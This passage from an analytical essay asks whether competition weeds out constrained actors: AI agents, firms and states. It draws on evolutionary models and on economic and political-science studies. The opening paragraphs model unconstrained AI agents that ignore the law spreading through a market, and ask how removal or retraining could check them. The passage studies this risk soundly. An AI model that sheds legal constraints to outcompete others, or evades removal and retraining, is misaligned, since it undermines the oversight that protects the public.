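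If the growth factors stay the same, the ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents starts at one to nine and is multiplied by 1.05 each period. The unconstrained agents make up 90 per cent when the ratio reaches nine to one, which is 81 times its starting value. That takes ln 81 / ln 1.05, or about 90 periods. They reach half the market after about 45 periods. Their share is then rising by about 1.2 percentage points per period, nearly three times as fast as at the start, so a slow beginning doesn't show that the advantage is small.

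Now suppose that the authorities catch and remove each unconstrained agent with probability *d* in any period. The growth factor falls to 1.05 × (1 − *d*), which is below 1 when *d* is greater than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

| Chance of removal per period | Unconstrained share at the start | After 45 periods | After 90 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 3% | 10% | 20% | 37% |
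| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.07% |

The equation is the same in every row. With a 10 per cent chance of removal, the covariance in the first period is about −0.005 instead of +0.0045, and natural selection favours the constraint. With a 3 per cent chance, enforcement only slows the process, and the unconstrained agents reach 90 per cent after about 240 periods. The equation does not specify the length of a period, so the time left to strengthen enforcement would be less than five years if a period is a week, or more than two centuries if it is a year.

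Repairing agents has a different effect from removing them. Suppose the authorities don't remove any, but developers find 2 per cent of the unconstrained agents each period and retrain them to obey the law. Retraining makes the second term negative. The unconstrained share still rises from 10 per cent, but it stops at 58 per cent, where the two terms cancel. Selection still favours the unconstrained agents as steadily as before, but retraining offsets it.

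### Trends without selection

A trend can also appear without selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner takes songs from five singers of the previous generation, and the songs become simpler in all three versions of the simulation. In the first version, singers with simple songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce what they hear. In the second, learners pick their teachers at random, but forget small details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners prefer singers with complicated songs, but simplify them so much that the average song still becomes simpler.

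The graphs of the three results look almost identical. Selection explains the trend in the first, has no effect in the second and opposes the trend in the third. Nettle admits that the Price equation is a tautology and that its values can be calculated only after the change has happened. But researchers can still use it to tell which of the three explanations is right if they can count who learned from whom.

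Experiments with people suggest that his second version applies to real cases. Researchers give someone a story or an invented language to reproduce, pass the result to the next person, and continue along a chain. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there can't be selection, yet the material soon changes in consistent directions. Nettle notes that regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms have emerged this way.

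Constraints can also weaken without selection. If every new manager enforced a safety rule slightly less strictly than their predecessor, the rule would weaken throughout an industry even if lax firms earned no more than strict ones. Declining safeguards are therefore weak evidence for the selection argument unless there is also evidence that the firms that dropped them did better.

### From paradigm to marginal cases

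In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. According to O'Connor's (2012) review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he places populations in a space with several dimensions. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, occupy one region, and minimal and marginal cases lie further out.

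One dimension is how faithfully traits are copied. If offspring differ too much from their parents, a useful trait disappears before anything can build on it. Perfect copying would be no better, because nothing new would arise. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases because they don't mutate, even though some spread faster than others.

Boudry and Friederich also consider horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between members of the same generation, as when a company borrows an idea from a competitor. In the strictest cases of natural selection, every individual inherits from a few parents, and lines of descent branch like a tree. With enough borrowing, the branches merge, and it is hard to tell which line has succeeded.

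A third dimension is the smoothness of what biologists call the fitness landscape. The landscape is smooth if small changes in a trait make only small differences to success, which lets selection improve something step by step. On a rugged landscape, one more small step may be ruinous. O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture this. She imagines one landscape that is moderately uneven everywhere and another that is half flat and half rugged. Both could have the same average smoothness, although populations would evolve differently on them. A firm's landscape could easily be of the second kind, if a hundred small lapses do it no harm and the next one causes a scandal. Godfrey-Smith responds to such worries by settling for scores of high, medium and low, and by treating the space as an aid to thinking.

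It also matters whether success depends on a variant's own features. A wolf with long legs catches more prey because of its legs, but a wolf that escapes lightning is only lucky. If AI companies succeeded mainly because of when they were founded or whom their founders knew, the successful ones would not share a particular attitude to safety, so copying them would not spread one. Another factor in the book is how much one member's success comes at another's expense, which may not be much in a fast-growing market.

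A population can move within this space. Godfrey-Smith argues that cells lost much of their Darwinian character as they came to live together in bodies, a process he calls de-Darwinising. Whether a skin cell leaves descendants now depends mostly on where it is in the body, and much less on its own traits. A strong institution might do something similar to the firms or agents inside it if it used some test other than competitive success to decide which of them could expand. Boudry and Friederich use the scale to argue that AI systems are some way from the paradigm case of a Darwinian population, as long as engineers design them with foresight.

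### Yudkowsky's doubts about firms

Firms also seem to be some way from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued against the idea of corporate evolution, although he was already warning about the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought there would be selection pressure wherever resources were limited and several competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objected that this did not establish how much pressure there would be.

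DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage can therefore last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread, and a second gene that depends on the first can then arise. Companies occasionally produce offspring by spinning off a division, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, the effects of selection from more than four generations ago have faded away, so they never accumulate.

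Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the ones we see are more competent than average. But he compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after they formed. The surviving stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones, so we don't expect stars to evolve mechanisms for burning longer. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this is culling. On Yudkowsky's account, people design the complicated features of a company, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information, where one bit decides between two equally likely possibilities.

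This is a strong argument against the idea that competition could build an elaborately cunning company without anyone intending it, but the selection argument requires much less. One reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of tiny self-copying robots that have a circuit to stop them multiplying. If the circuit fails in one robot and its descendants inherit the fault, they could multiply disastrously after a single step of selection, without evolving anything complex. Dropping a constraint is more like breaking that circuit than evolving an eye. Raising the unconstrained share from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies it by nine, which corresponds to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the handful Yudkowsky allows might be enough.

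Poor copying still matters. In the example without enforcement, suppose that in each period 5 per cent of agents of either type leave a successor with the opposite attitude to the law. If both types grew equally fast, the market would settle at an even split. With the 5 per cent growth advantage, the unconstrained share settles at about 60 per cent and never gets near 90. If 20 per cent switch, it settles at about 52 per cent, so the advantage has almost no effect. If firms lose both principles and vices as readily as Yudkowsky suggests, then selection can't remove a constraint from the market, though some firms will keep losing it through poor copying.

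Yudkowsky also uses the Price equation to argue that selection depends on relative fitness. A gene that makes its bearer save the entire species doesn't become more common, because everyone benefits equally. By the same reasoning, a careful AI company that prevented a disaster for the whole industry would gain no market share from it unless customers or governments rewarded that company in particular.

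His objection to corporate evolution doesn't carry over directly to AI systems, since software can be copied very accurately. But he also describes how accurate copying could prevent evolution. If designers encrypted a machine's building instructions so that any error scrambled them completely, all the working copies would be the same, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. Developers who wanted to preserve a constraint would still have to worry about variants that people make deliberately.

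### Generalised Darwinism

Another of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a successful idea can spread from one corporation to another without any corporation having offspring. A third disagreed, saying that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it since the 1930s. The dispute is partly about how well firms imitate each other and partly about whether corporations or ideas are what evolves.

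Generalised Darwinism is the view that Darwin's principles apply outside biology, wherever something varies, persists and spreads at different rates. Richard Dawkins called an early version "universal Darwinism" in a 1983 essay, where he argued that on any planet, only natural selection could produce, without a designer, complexity that looks designed. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* summarises the biological pattern as adaptive change through the repeated copying of selected variants. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen applied the view to economies and societies in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). In their account, the things copied within and between firms are mainly habits and routines, such as a way of checking a product before release, and a firm's success affects which routines survive. They add that Darwinian principles explain little without a detailed account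 of how a particular industry works.

This partly answers Yudkowsky, because a routine can outlast several chief executives even though a company may not resemble its grandparent. Godfrey-Smith also helps by arguing that selection doesn't require faithful copying, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population.

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that much of culture doesn't spread by copying. A student taking lecture notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistakes without thinking, and an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to their own taste. People partly rebuild what they learn, and if they rebuild it in similar ways, they keep returning to the same results, which the paper calls attractors. It treats selection as a special case of this process. A constraint could survive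 in the same way if every new engineer at a careless firm put back the safety check that common sense or professional training suggested.

Nettle also points out that one can calculate fitness only if it is clear who inherited what from whom, and he cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that where there are too many parents, there are no parents. A firm that draws its safety policy from competitors, a regulator, consultants and its own staff doesn't obviously have a parent. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, suggests that different kinds of explanation suit different levels of detail, so the Darwinian description may work for an industry over decades even if it fails for a single decision within a firm.

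Even when routines evolve, they may not benefit the firms that use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that once people can learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who have it. For example, a reckless way of launching products could spread because managers admire it, even while bankrupting many of the firms that adopt it. Its spread therefore wouldn't show that scruples put a firm at a disadvantage.

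## Whether markets weed out scrupulous firms

Long before anyone applied the selection argument to AI, economists used a version of it to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit against the objection that few managers know how to. If markets remove the firms that fall short, the survivors will look like maximisers, whatever their managers intend. A market that selected this strictly would also remove firms whose scruples cost them money.

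### Survivors that look like maximisers

Armen Alchian made the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road would still be driving. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict this without assuming that any traveller knew. If somebody then moved the petrol to another road, the traffic would appear there instead, although no traveller had changed course.

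Alchian argued that a firm had to make a profit to survive, but not the largest profit possible, so a scrupulous firm could last as long as its scruples cost less than the profit it would otherwise make. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He compared firms to leaves, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight, and argued that firms that happen to maximise profit prosper and expand, while the others lose resources and survive only if somebody supplies more from outside. But a firm that makes a 6 per cent profit when it could have made 8 isn't losing resources. Friedman's conclusion holds only where competition is so intense that any firm making less than the maximum profit makes a loss.

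In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose had already objected to Alchian's reasoning. She argued that animals compete fiercely because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, whereas new firms appear because people hope to make money from them. Alchian's argument was supposed to work whatever people wanted, but it therefore depended on their wanting profit. Penrose added that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. This matters for the fourth premise, that nothing outside the competition changes what succeeds, since a firm that dislikes a safety law can lobby against it.

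Sidney Winter asked in the 1960s what would have to be true for Friedman's claim to hold. Firms must keep doing whatever made them successful. If they behaved at random, as Friedman allowed they might, this year's winners would be no more likely than other firms to behave profitably next year. Some firm must already be behaving in the most profitable way, and conditions must stay the same long enough for it to outgrow the rest. Profitable firms must also use their profits to expand. Suppose a lax firm earns 10 per cent a year on its capital and pays half of that to its owners, while a careful one earns 7 per cent and reinvests everything. The careful firm grows at 7 per cent a year and the lax one at 5, so the careful firm doubles in size relative to its rival in about 37 years.

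Richard Nelson and Winter built a full theory on this basis in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, search for new ones when profits are disappointing, and grow or shrink according to the results. Selection in their models may favour merely adequate routines if nobody has found better ones. This gives inefficient firms some protection but scrupulous firms less, because their rivals don't have to discover how to drop a scruple.

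### How strictly markets select

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets do not quickly remove weak ones. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.9 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. A scruple that raises costs by 3 per cent is small compared with these differences, so a well-run firm could afford several.

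The spread doesn't prove that selection is weak, since new differences may appear as fast as the market removes old ones. Syverson also reports that plants typically keep between 60 and 80 per cent of their productivity advantage from one year to the next. If that rate continued, between 8 and 33 per cent of the advantage would remain after five years. This is another example of poor copying, although a company's attitude to the law could well last longer than its lead in productivity.

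Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) found that markets selected for profitability, which depended more on having willing customers than on producing cheaply. Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster and her colleagues avoided this by studying eleven products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice, for which the American census records physical quantities. A plant with efficiency one standard deviation above average was roughly one percentage point less likely to close within five years, compared with more than five points for a plant with demand one standard deviation above average.

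A scruple that customers will pay for can therefore help a firm survive, even if it raises production costs. But scruples that customers dislike may threaten a firm's survival, because losing customers appears to be more dangerous than having high costs.

### What a scruple costs its owner

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) defended the second premise, that dropping a constraint improves an actor's chances. He used five examples of practices that people usually blame on greed, but no statistics. In the simplest, one firm hires children because they are cheaper than adults, and lowers its prices. Its competitors then earn less. They may have to hire children to stay in business, but even if they don't, their owners have less money to spend on ethical conduct, which Shleifer treats as something people buy more of when they are richer.

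His example of corruption shows that the mechanism is selective. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff saves money and can undercut honest importers, so the practice spreads. An officer who demands a bribe for a permit that the importer was entitled to anyway only adds to the importer's costs. Competition among importers does nothing to spread this second kind of bribery, and the victim has a reason to report it. (Shleifer thinks it spreads in some countries for another reason, which is that officials have to buy their jobs and need bribes to pay for them.)

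The same mechanism also works against vices. Shleifer builds on Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which argued that employers who refuse to hire members of some group have to pay higher wages, and that this puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. Refusing to hire the best applicant out of prejudice is also a constraint, but few people would want to preserve it.

Shleifer doubts that consumers will punish bad conduct soon enough to save well-behaved firms, because most people want cheap shoes and don't ask who made them. Persuasion works best on firms such as Nike, whose famous name gives it money to spare. He also expects regulation to work poorly where the state is weak. But he predicts that competition will improve ethical behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on enforcement and on behaving ethically.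 He doesn't estimate how long this will take, and a scrupulous firm could easily go bankrupt in the meantime.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a very different result with a formal model. Suppose a garage tests cars for emissions, and a false pass is worth $20 to a customer whose car should fail. The owner would give up $25 to avoid issuing a false pass. If she sets her own prices, she would rather keep the customer by taking $20 off the price of an honest test. An owner who would give up only $15 would rather cheat. The number of other garages doesn't affect either decision.

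In general, a supplier chooses the level of ethical conduct, *a*, at which

*c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*) = *αW*′(*a*).

The first term is what slightly better conduct adds to the cost of each unit, and the second is the discount that customers need in return (it is negative if they like good conduct). The right-hand side is the benefit to society multiplied by the weight *α* that the supplier gives it. The equation has no term for competition because two effects of competition cancel exactly. More rivals make it easier for customers to leave, but they also push down prices, so each customer is less worth cheating for.

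The result depends on flexible prices. Suppose the state fixes the price of a test, and each customer who stays brings in $200 of profit from repairs. If the nearest rival is far away, an honest fail might raise the chance of losing the customer by 5 percentage points, which costs the owner $10 on average. With several rivals on the same street, the chance might rise by 20 points, which costs $40. The owner who would give up $25 to stay honest is now honest in the first case and cheats in the second. When customers want good conduct, however, fixed prices have the opposite effect, because suppliers who can't compete on price compete by behaving better.

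Even with flexible prices, the owner can't offer a $20 discount if competition has reduced her margin to $10. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under intense competition, suppliers with different scruples all end up behaving like the least scrupulous one. A single profit-seeking firm entering a market of charities is enough to cause this. The severity of the outcome depends on that firm's conduct, which still reflects what its staff, investors and customers care about.

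The model also assumes that suppliers care about harm in proportion to how much they cause. If the garage owner instead thinks cheating is simply wrong, and feels no worse about a thousand false passes than about ten, she gains more from cheating as her business grows but feels no guiltier. Competition that leaves each firm with more customers would then make her more likely to cheat.

Shleifer disagrees with Dewatripont and Tirole mainly about the $25. In their model it stays the same however poor the owner becomes, but Shleifer expects it to fall as her income falls. If he is right, competition can erode scruples even when prices are free to adjust.

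### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licensed private garages to test car emissions and fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) and compared pass rates, controlling for neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

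About 93 per cent of cars passed and 7 per cent failed. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 with all the controls. An increase of 0.07 points means that about one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed instead. These estimates assume that every competitor has the same effect, but the effect of the first was about three times as large.

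A crowded neighbourhood might have better mechanics or better-kept cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A facility can cheat by erasing the fault codes from a car's computer just before the test, but the computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars built up to 2000 and only one for newer cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. At facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby competitors.

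This is good evidence for the second premise. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth far more than the test. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at new garages, most of which closed within two years, compared with 0.07 points at established ones.

It is weaker evidence that the market weeded out honest garages. If established garages became more lenient when a rival opened nearby, they were in a trap. Selection played a part only if strict garages also closed more often or grew more slowly. The effect on strictness was modest. Of the garages without a close competitor, 10.9 per cent were in the strictest tenth statewide, compared with 9.1 per cent of those with at least one.

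The state tried to make cheating less successful. It carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some undercover, but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109. Tightening the rule on incomplete self-checks probably did more, because it made cheating harder instead of relying on catching it afterwards.

The study covers a market in which the customer wants the supplier to break the law and the public is harmed. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, competition does harm in just this situation when the price is fixed, so the study's finding shouldn't be extended to markets where customers would be the victims.

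### Experiments on mice and puzzles

Experiments can test whether competition changes people's behaviour or merely attracts a different sort of person, because the researcher decides who competes. This is hard to tell from a real market. In the best-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) gave students in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. When people decided alone, 46 per cent let the mouse die for €10. In another version, a seller with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers in each group, 76 per cent of the 54 sellers were.

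Most of the increase came from moving to a market with one buyer and one seller, where nobody competed for a partner. Sharing the decision with someone else, or watching others trade, may have mattered more than competition. A later experiment by Falk and colleagues, which Dewatripont and Tirole describe, isolated one possible reason. In groups of eight, a mouse survived only if everyone gave up their €10, and many more people kept the money than when they decided alone. They could tell themselves that the mouse would probably die anyway. A firm is in a similar position if it expects a competitor to sell whatever it refuses to sell.

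Results vary with the design of the experiment. In an experiment by Björn Bartling and colleagues, also described by Dewatripont and Tirole, sellers chose between a clean product and a cheaper one that harmed a third party. Stronger competition didn't reduce the concern people showed for the third party.

Because earlier results were so mixed, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. In one design, people received 10p for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competitive version got another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize at a dull task and then decided how much of 50p to give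 to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Falk and Szech's rise from 46 to 72 per cent is roughly six times as large on a comparable scale.

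Results varied between designs by more than chance can explain. Seven designs showed a harmful effect at the 5 per cent level, two showed a beneficial one and 36 showed neither. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design of this kind could easily give any result from −0.48 to +0.31, so one experiment is weak evidence about competition in general. They also found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, and the average effect shrank to −0.066 once they allowed for four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other.

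In 26 of the designs, behaving badly helped people to win, as in the second premise. Results from these designs did not differ reliably from the rest, though Huber and colleagues warn that they had limited power to detect a difference. The stakes were also small, the participants were strangers, and nobody's livelihood was at risk.

None of these experiments allowed the winners to become more common. They measure how much competition changes individuals' behaviour within a few minutes. Even if that effect is small, selection over twenty years could still be strong if the few who cheat take over the market. The small effect does count against the idea that competition quickly corrupts nearly everyone.

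### The California effect

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes competition that raised standards. American federal law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and let other states adopt them. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they developed cleaner cars for it. They then had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere, and those that were ahead could gain from limits their rivals would struggle to meet. German carmakers that already sold cleaner cars in America supported stricter rules in Europe for similar reasons. Vogel called this the California effect, in contrast to the Delaware effect, in which American states compete for company registrations by relaxing their company law.

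California changed which cars succeeded by making clean exhaust a condition of entry to a rich market. A small or poor state could not have done the same, because carmakers would have stopped selling there. The effect is also stronger for products than for how firms make them, because an inspector can test a car at the border but can't tell from it how the factory treated its workers.

The inspector must also be able to trust the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Chopra and his co-authors later compared carmakers' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the competition each model faced, and found more cheating where competition was fierce.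 Carmakers set their own prices, so this finding counts against Dewatripont and Tirole's claim that competition makes no difference when prices are flexible. It also suggests that a strict standard may reward deception if the regulator measures the wrong thing.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to show that competition need not make a dangerous technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for customers. They credit better engineering and national and international regulation, but also passengers, who, they argue, mainly demanded safe flights. They cite Pan Am as a company that suffered for a security lapse. It went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its security failures and led to costly settlements. However, Pan Am had been losing money for years before the bombing, so its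 bankruptcy isn't clear evidence that markets punish carelessness.

In 1978 the US Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. Competition became much fiercer and some famous airlines failed, yet fatal accidents became rarer over the following decades. This shows that stronger competition need not erode safety, but not that competition improved it, since every airline had to satisfy the same inspectors.

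Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) gives a reason to think the inspectors mattered. She studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Shleifer's argument predicts this, because an airline with little money has less to spend on precautions. If passengers had been good at recognising and avoiding risky airlines, careful airlines should have had a large enough advantage to cover the cost of their precautions.

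Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when inspectors rely on the firm they are inspecting. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320, and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. New flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the affair cost Boeing billions of dollars. The market eventually punished the company, but few passengers could have known about the software before the first crash.

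Consumer demand explains even less of nuclear power's safety record. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of electricity, even counting the major accidents, and that the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core has fallen over the decades. Critics had expected competing suppliers to build cheap reactors and let safety slip. But electricity from a careful plant is the same as electricity from a careless one, and households can't choose which reactor their power comes from. For decades, many reactors also belonged to state companies or to utilities that could pass their approved costs on to customers, so they faced little competition that could have eroded safety. Regulators decided who could run a reactor. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention analysts who think the rules have become so strict that they have held the industry back,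 which would be strange if the market had been setting the safety standard.

A better test came when several American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which earned whatever the market paid for their power. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

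The federal safety regulator oversaw both groups, so the comparison shows what competition did under strict supervision. One likely explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a reason to prevent the small faults that cause shutdowns. The second premise is false for these precautions, because dropping them loses money. It may still be true of precautions against an accident so rare that most owners will never experience one. Those precautions do little to keep a reactor running day to day, and American law limits how much the owner would have to pay for such an accident.

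## Whether international rivalry weeds out restrained states

No authority supervises states the way the federal regulator supervised both groups of reactors. Political scientists call this absence of a common government anarchy, by which they don't mean disorder. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that anarchy makes states resemble each other, whatever their constitutions or their leaders' intentions. A state under attack can't count on anyone to rescue it, so each has to provide for its own defence, and one that does so badly may lose territory or disappear.

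Waltz thought that states become alike partly through socialisation, adopting the habits of those around them. When the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, Trotsky expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the foreign ministry. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending an international conference in Genoa in conventional dress. Waltz thought competition also made states alike, because it rewards successful methods and punishes states that ignore them. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other powers copied its general staff.

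John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), points out that Waltz relied on selection because he didn't want to assume that states are rational. In Waltz's theory, states ignore the balance of power quite often and suffer for it. Alchian's travellers didn't need a map for much the same reason, but selection worked on them because those on the wrong roads ran out of petrol. Waltz himself noticed that few states die compared with firms, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies like Ford and IBM. If he was right, most of the similarity he describes among states must come from leaders deciding to imitate their rivals, which they could also decide not to do.

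### When competition overrides choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe made an argument similar to Waltz's but limited it to particular circumstances, whereas Waltz's can easily sound like a law. Dafoe is a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a logic of its own and reshapes societies whether or not they want it to. Many historians of technology had dismissed it because whenever they studied an invention closely, they found people arguing and making choices. Dafoe replied that both sides could be right at different scales, since people can make real choices in a design meeting while civilisations move in the same direction over centuries.

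He called the mechanism behind this "military–economic adaptationism". Societies can live in many ways for a while, but military and economic competition limits which ways can last. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalled a historian's remark that technology merely opens a door, and answered that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Scale is the condition that Dafoe stresses most, and his description of the mechanism implies three more. Competition should override a society's choices when:

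1. it has rivals that want the same resources or might attack, and that can reach it;
2. the technology or practice in question gives those who adopt it a large advantage in wealth or arms;
3. the pressure has a long time to work, so that the prediction concerns whole societies over decades and not one government's next decision;
4. no shared rule or culture protects those who decline.

Dafoe allows for the last of these when he says that military competition "has declined a lot" in the modern era and that a more global culture can change what selection favours. He adds that governments still act out of fear of falling behind an adversary.

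His main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and, he says, paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. This overstates the loss, since farmers went on using muskets against wild boar, but Japan's weapons did fall far behind Europe's. The policy lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and its successors began learning all they could from the West.

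Japan's restraint made sense in 1650. The shoguns had ended the wars between Japanese warlords, and the sea kept everyone else away, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed. The restraint lasted while the first condition was false and collapsed when steam made it true. Dafoe admits that few cases are this clean, so Japan's case doesn't show how often competition wins. His other example, British electricity, is weaker. He says Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its local democracy, until the Second World War made them too expensive. But Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926, and much of it was running by the mid-1930s.

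Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for the same pressure in two centuries of data on many countries. They found that states adopt new technology faster when power is spread among several rivals than when one or two dominate, and they attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This supports the first condition. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because a government that hurries to build railways or telephone lines usually has no scruples about doing so.

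### Which states disappeared

If rivalry weeds out restrained states, they should die more often than other states. In *State Death*, Fazal counted 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000, and about three quarters of them were violent. She found that the most vulnerable were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, so each has a reason to move first, however the buffer behaves. Japan, for example, annexed Korea in 1910 after fighting both China and Russia for influence there. Buffer states die because of their location, so their deaths are poor evidence that restraint is dangerous.

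Fazal counted only states that others recognised. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, added groups that had controlled territory without recognition since 1810, and found that winning conflicts didn't coincide with longer survival. Defeat did raise the risk of death in his data, according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). A state that drops a restraint to win wars may therefore gain little in lifespan, though it could gain something if the restraint would have led to defeat. His findings also fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism, Waltz's school, according to the review.

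Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Powerful states still invaded others, but they usually replaced the government and left the borders alone. *Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths, 2014) found that secession movements became much more common in the same period, and argued that changes in security, trade and norms had made statehood more attractive. A small country could now reasonably hope to survive without a large army.

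This change happened without a world government, which is strong evidence that what succeeds between states can change. Its cause is harder to establish. Nuclear weapons made wars between great powers far more dangerous, and a conqueror gains less from seizing a modern economy than from seizing farmland or mines, so conquest might have declined even without the norm against it. Fazal also warns that the norm could erode if American power or preferences changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most serious challenge to the norm in decades, and other countries sent Ukraine weapons but didn't fight in its defence.

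In earlier centuries competition did remove whole kinds of political organisation. Late medieval Europe had city-states such as Venice and leagues of trading towns such as the Hansa, as well as kingdoms like France that were turning into sovereign states. Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), thought the usual explanation for the sovereign state's victory, that it could raise bigger armies, was incomplete because small states survived for centuries alongside large ones. Sovereign states were also better at standardising coins, weights and laws, and their rulers could make promises that bound everybody in their territory. The Hansa couldn't guarantee that each of its towns would honour a treaty, so foreign rulers preferred to deal with other sovereigns. People in the rival systems copied the sovereign state or moved to places that had adopted it.

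Spruyt's account complicates the second premise. A king who could make his merchants keep a treaty was more constrained than a league whose towns could ignore one, and he got better agreements because of that constraint.

### What states make of anarchy

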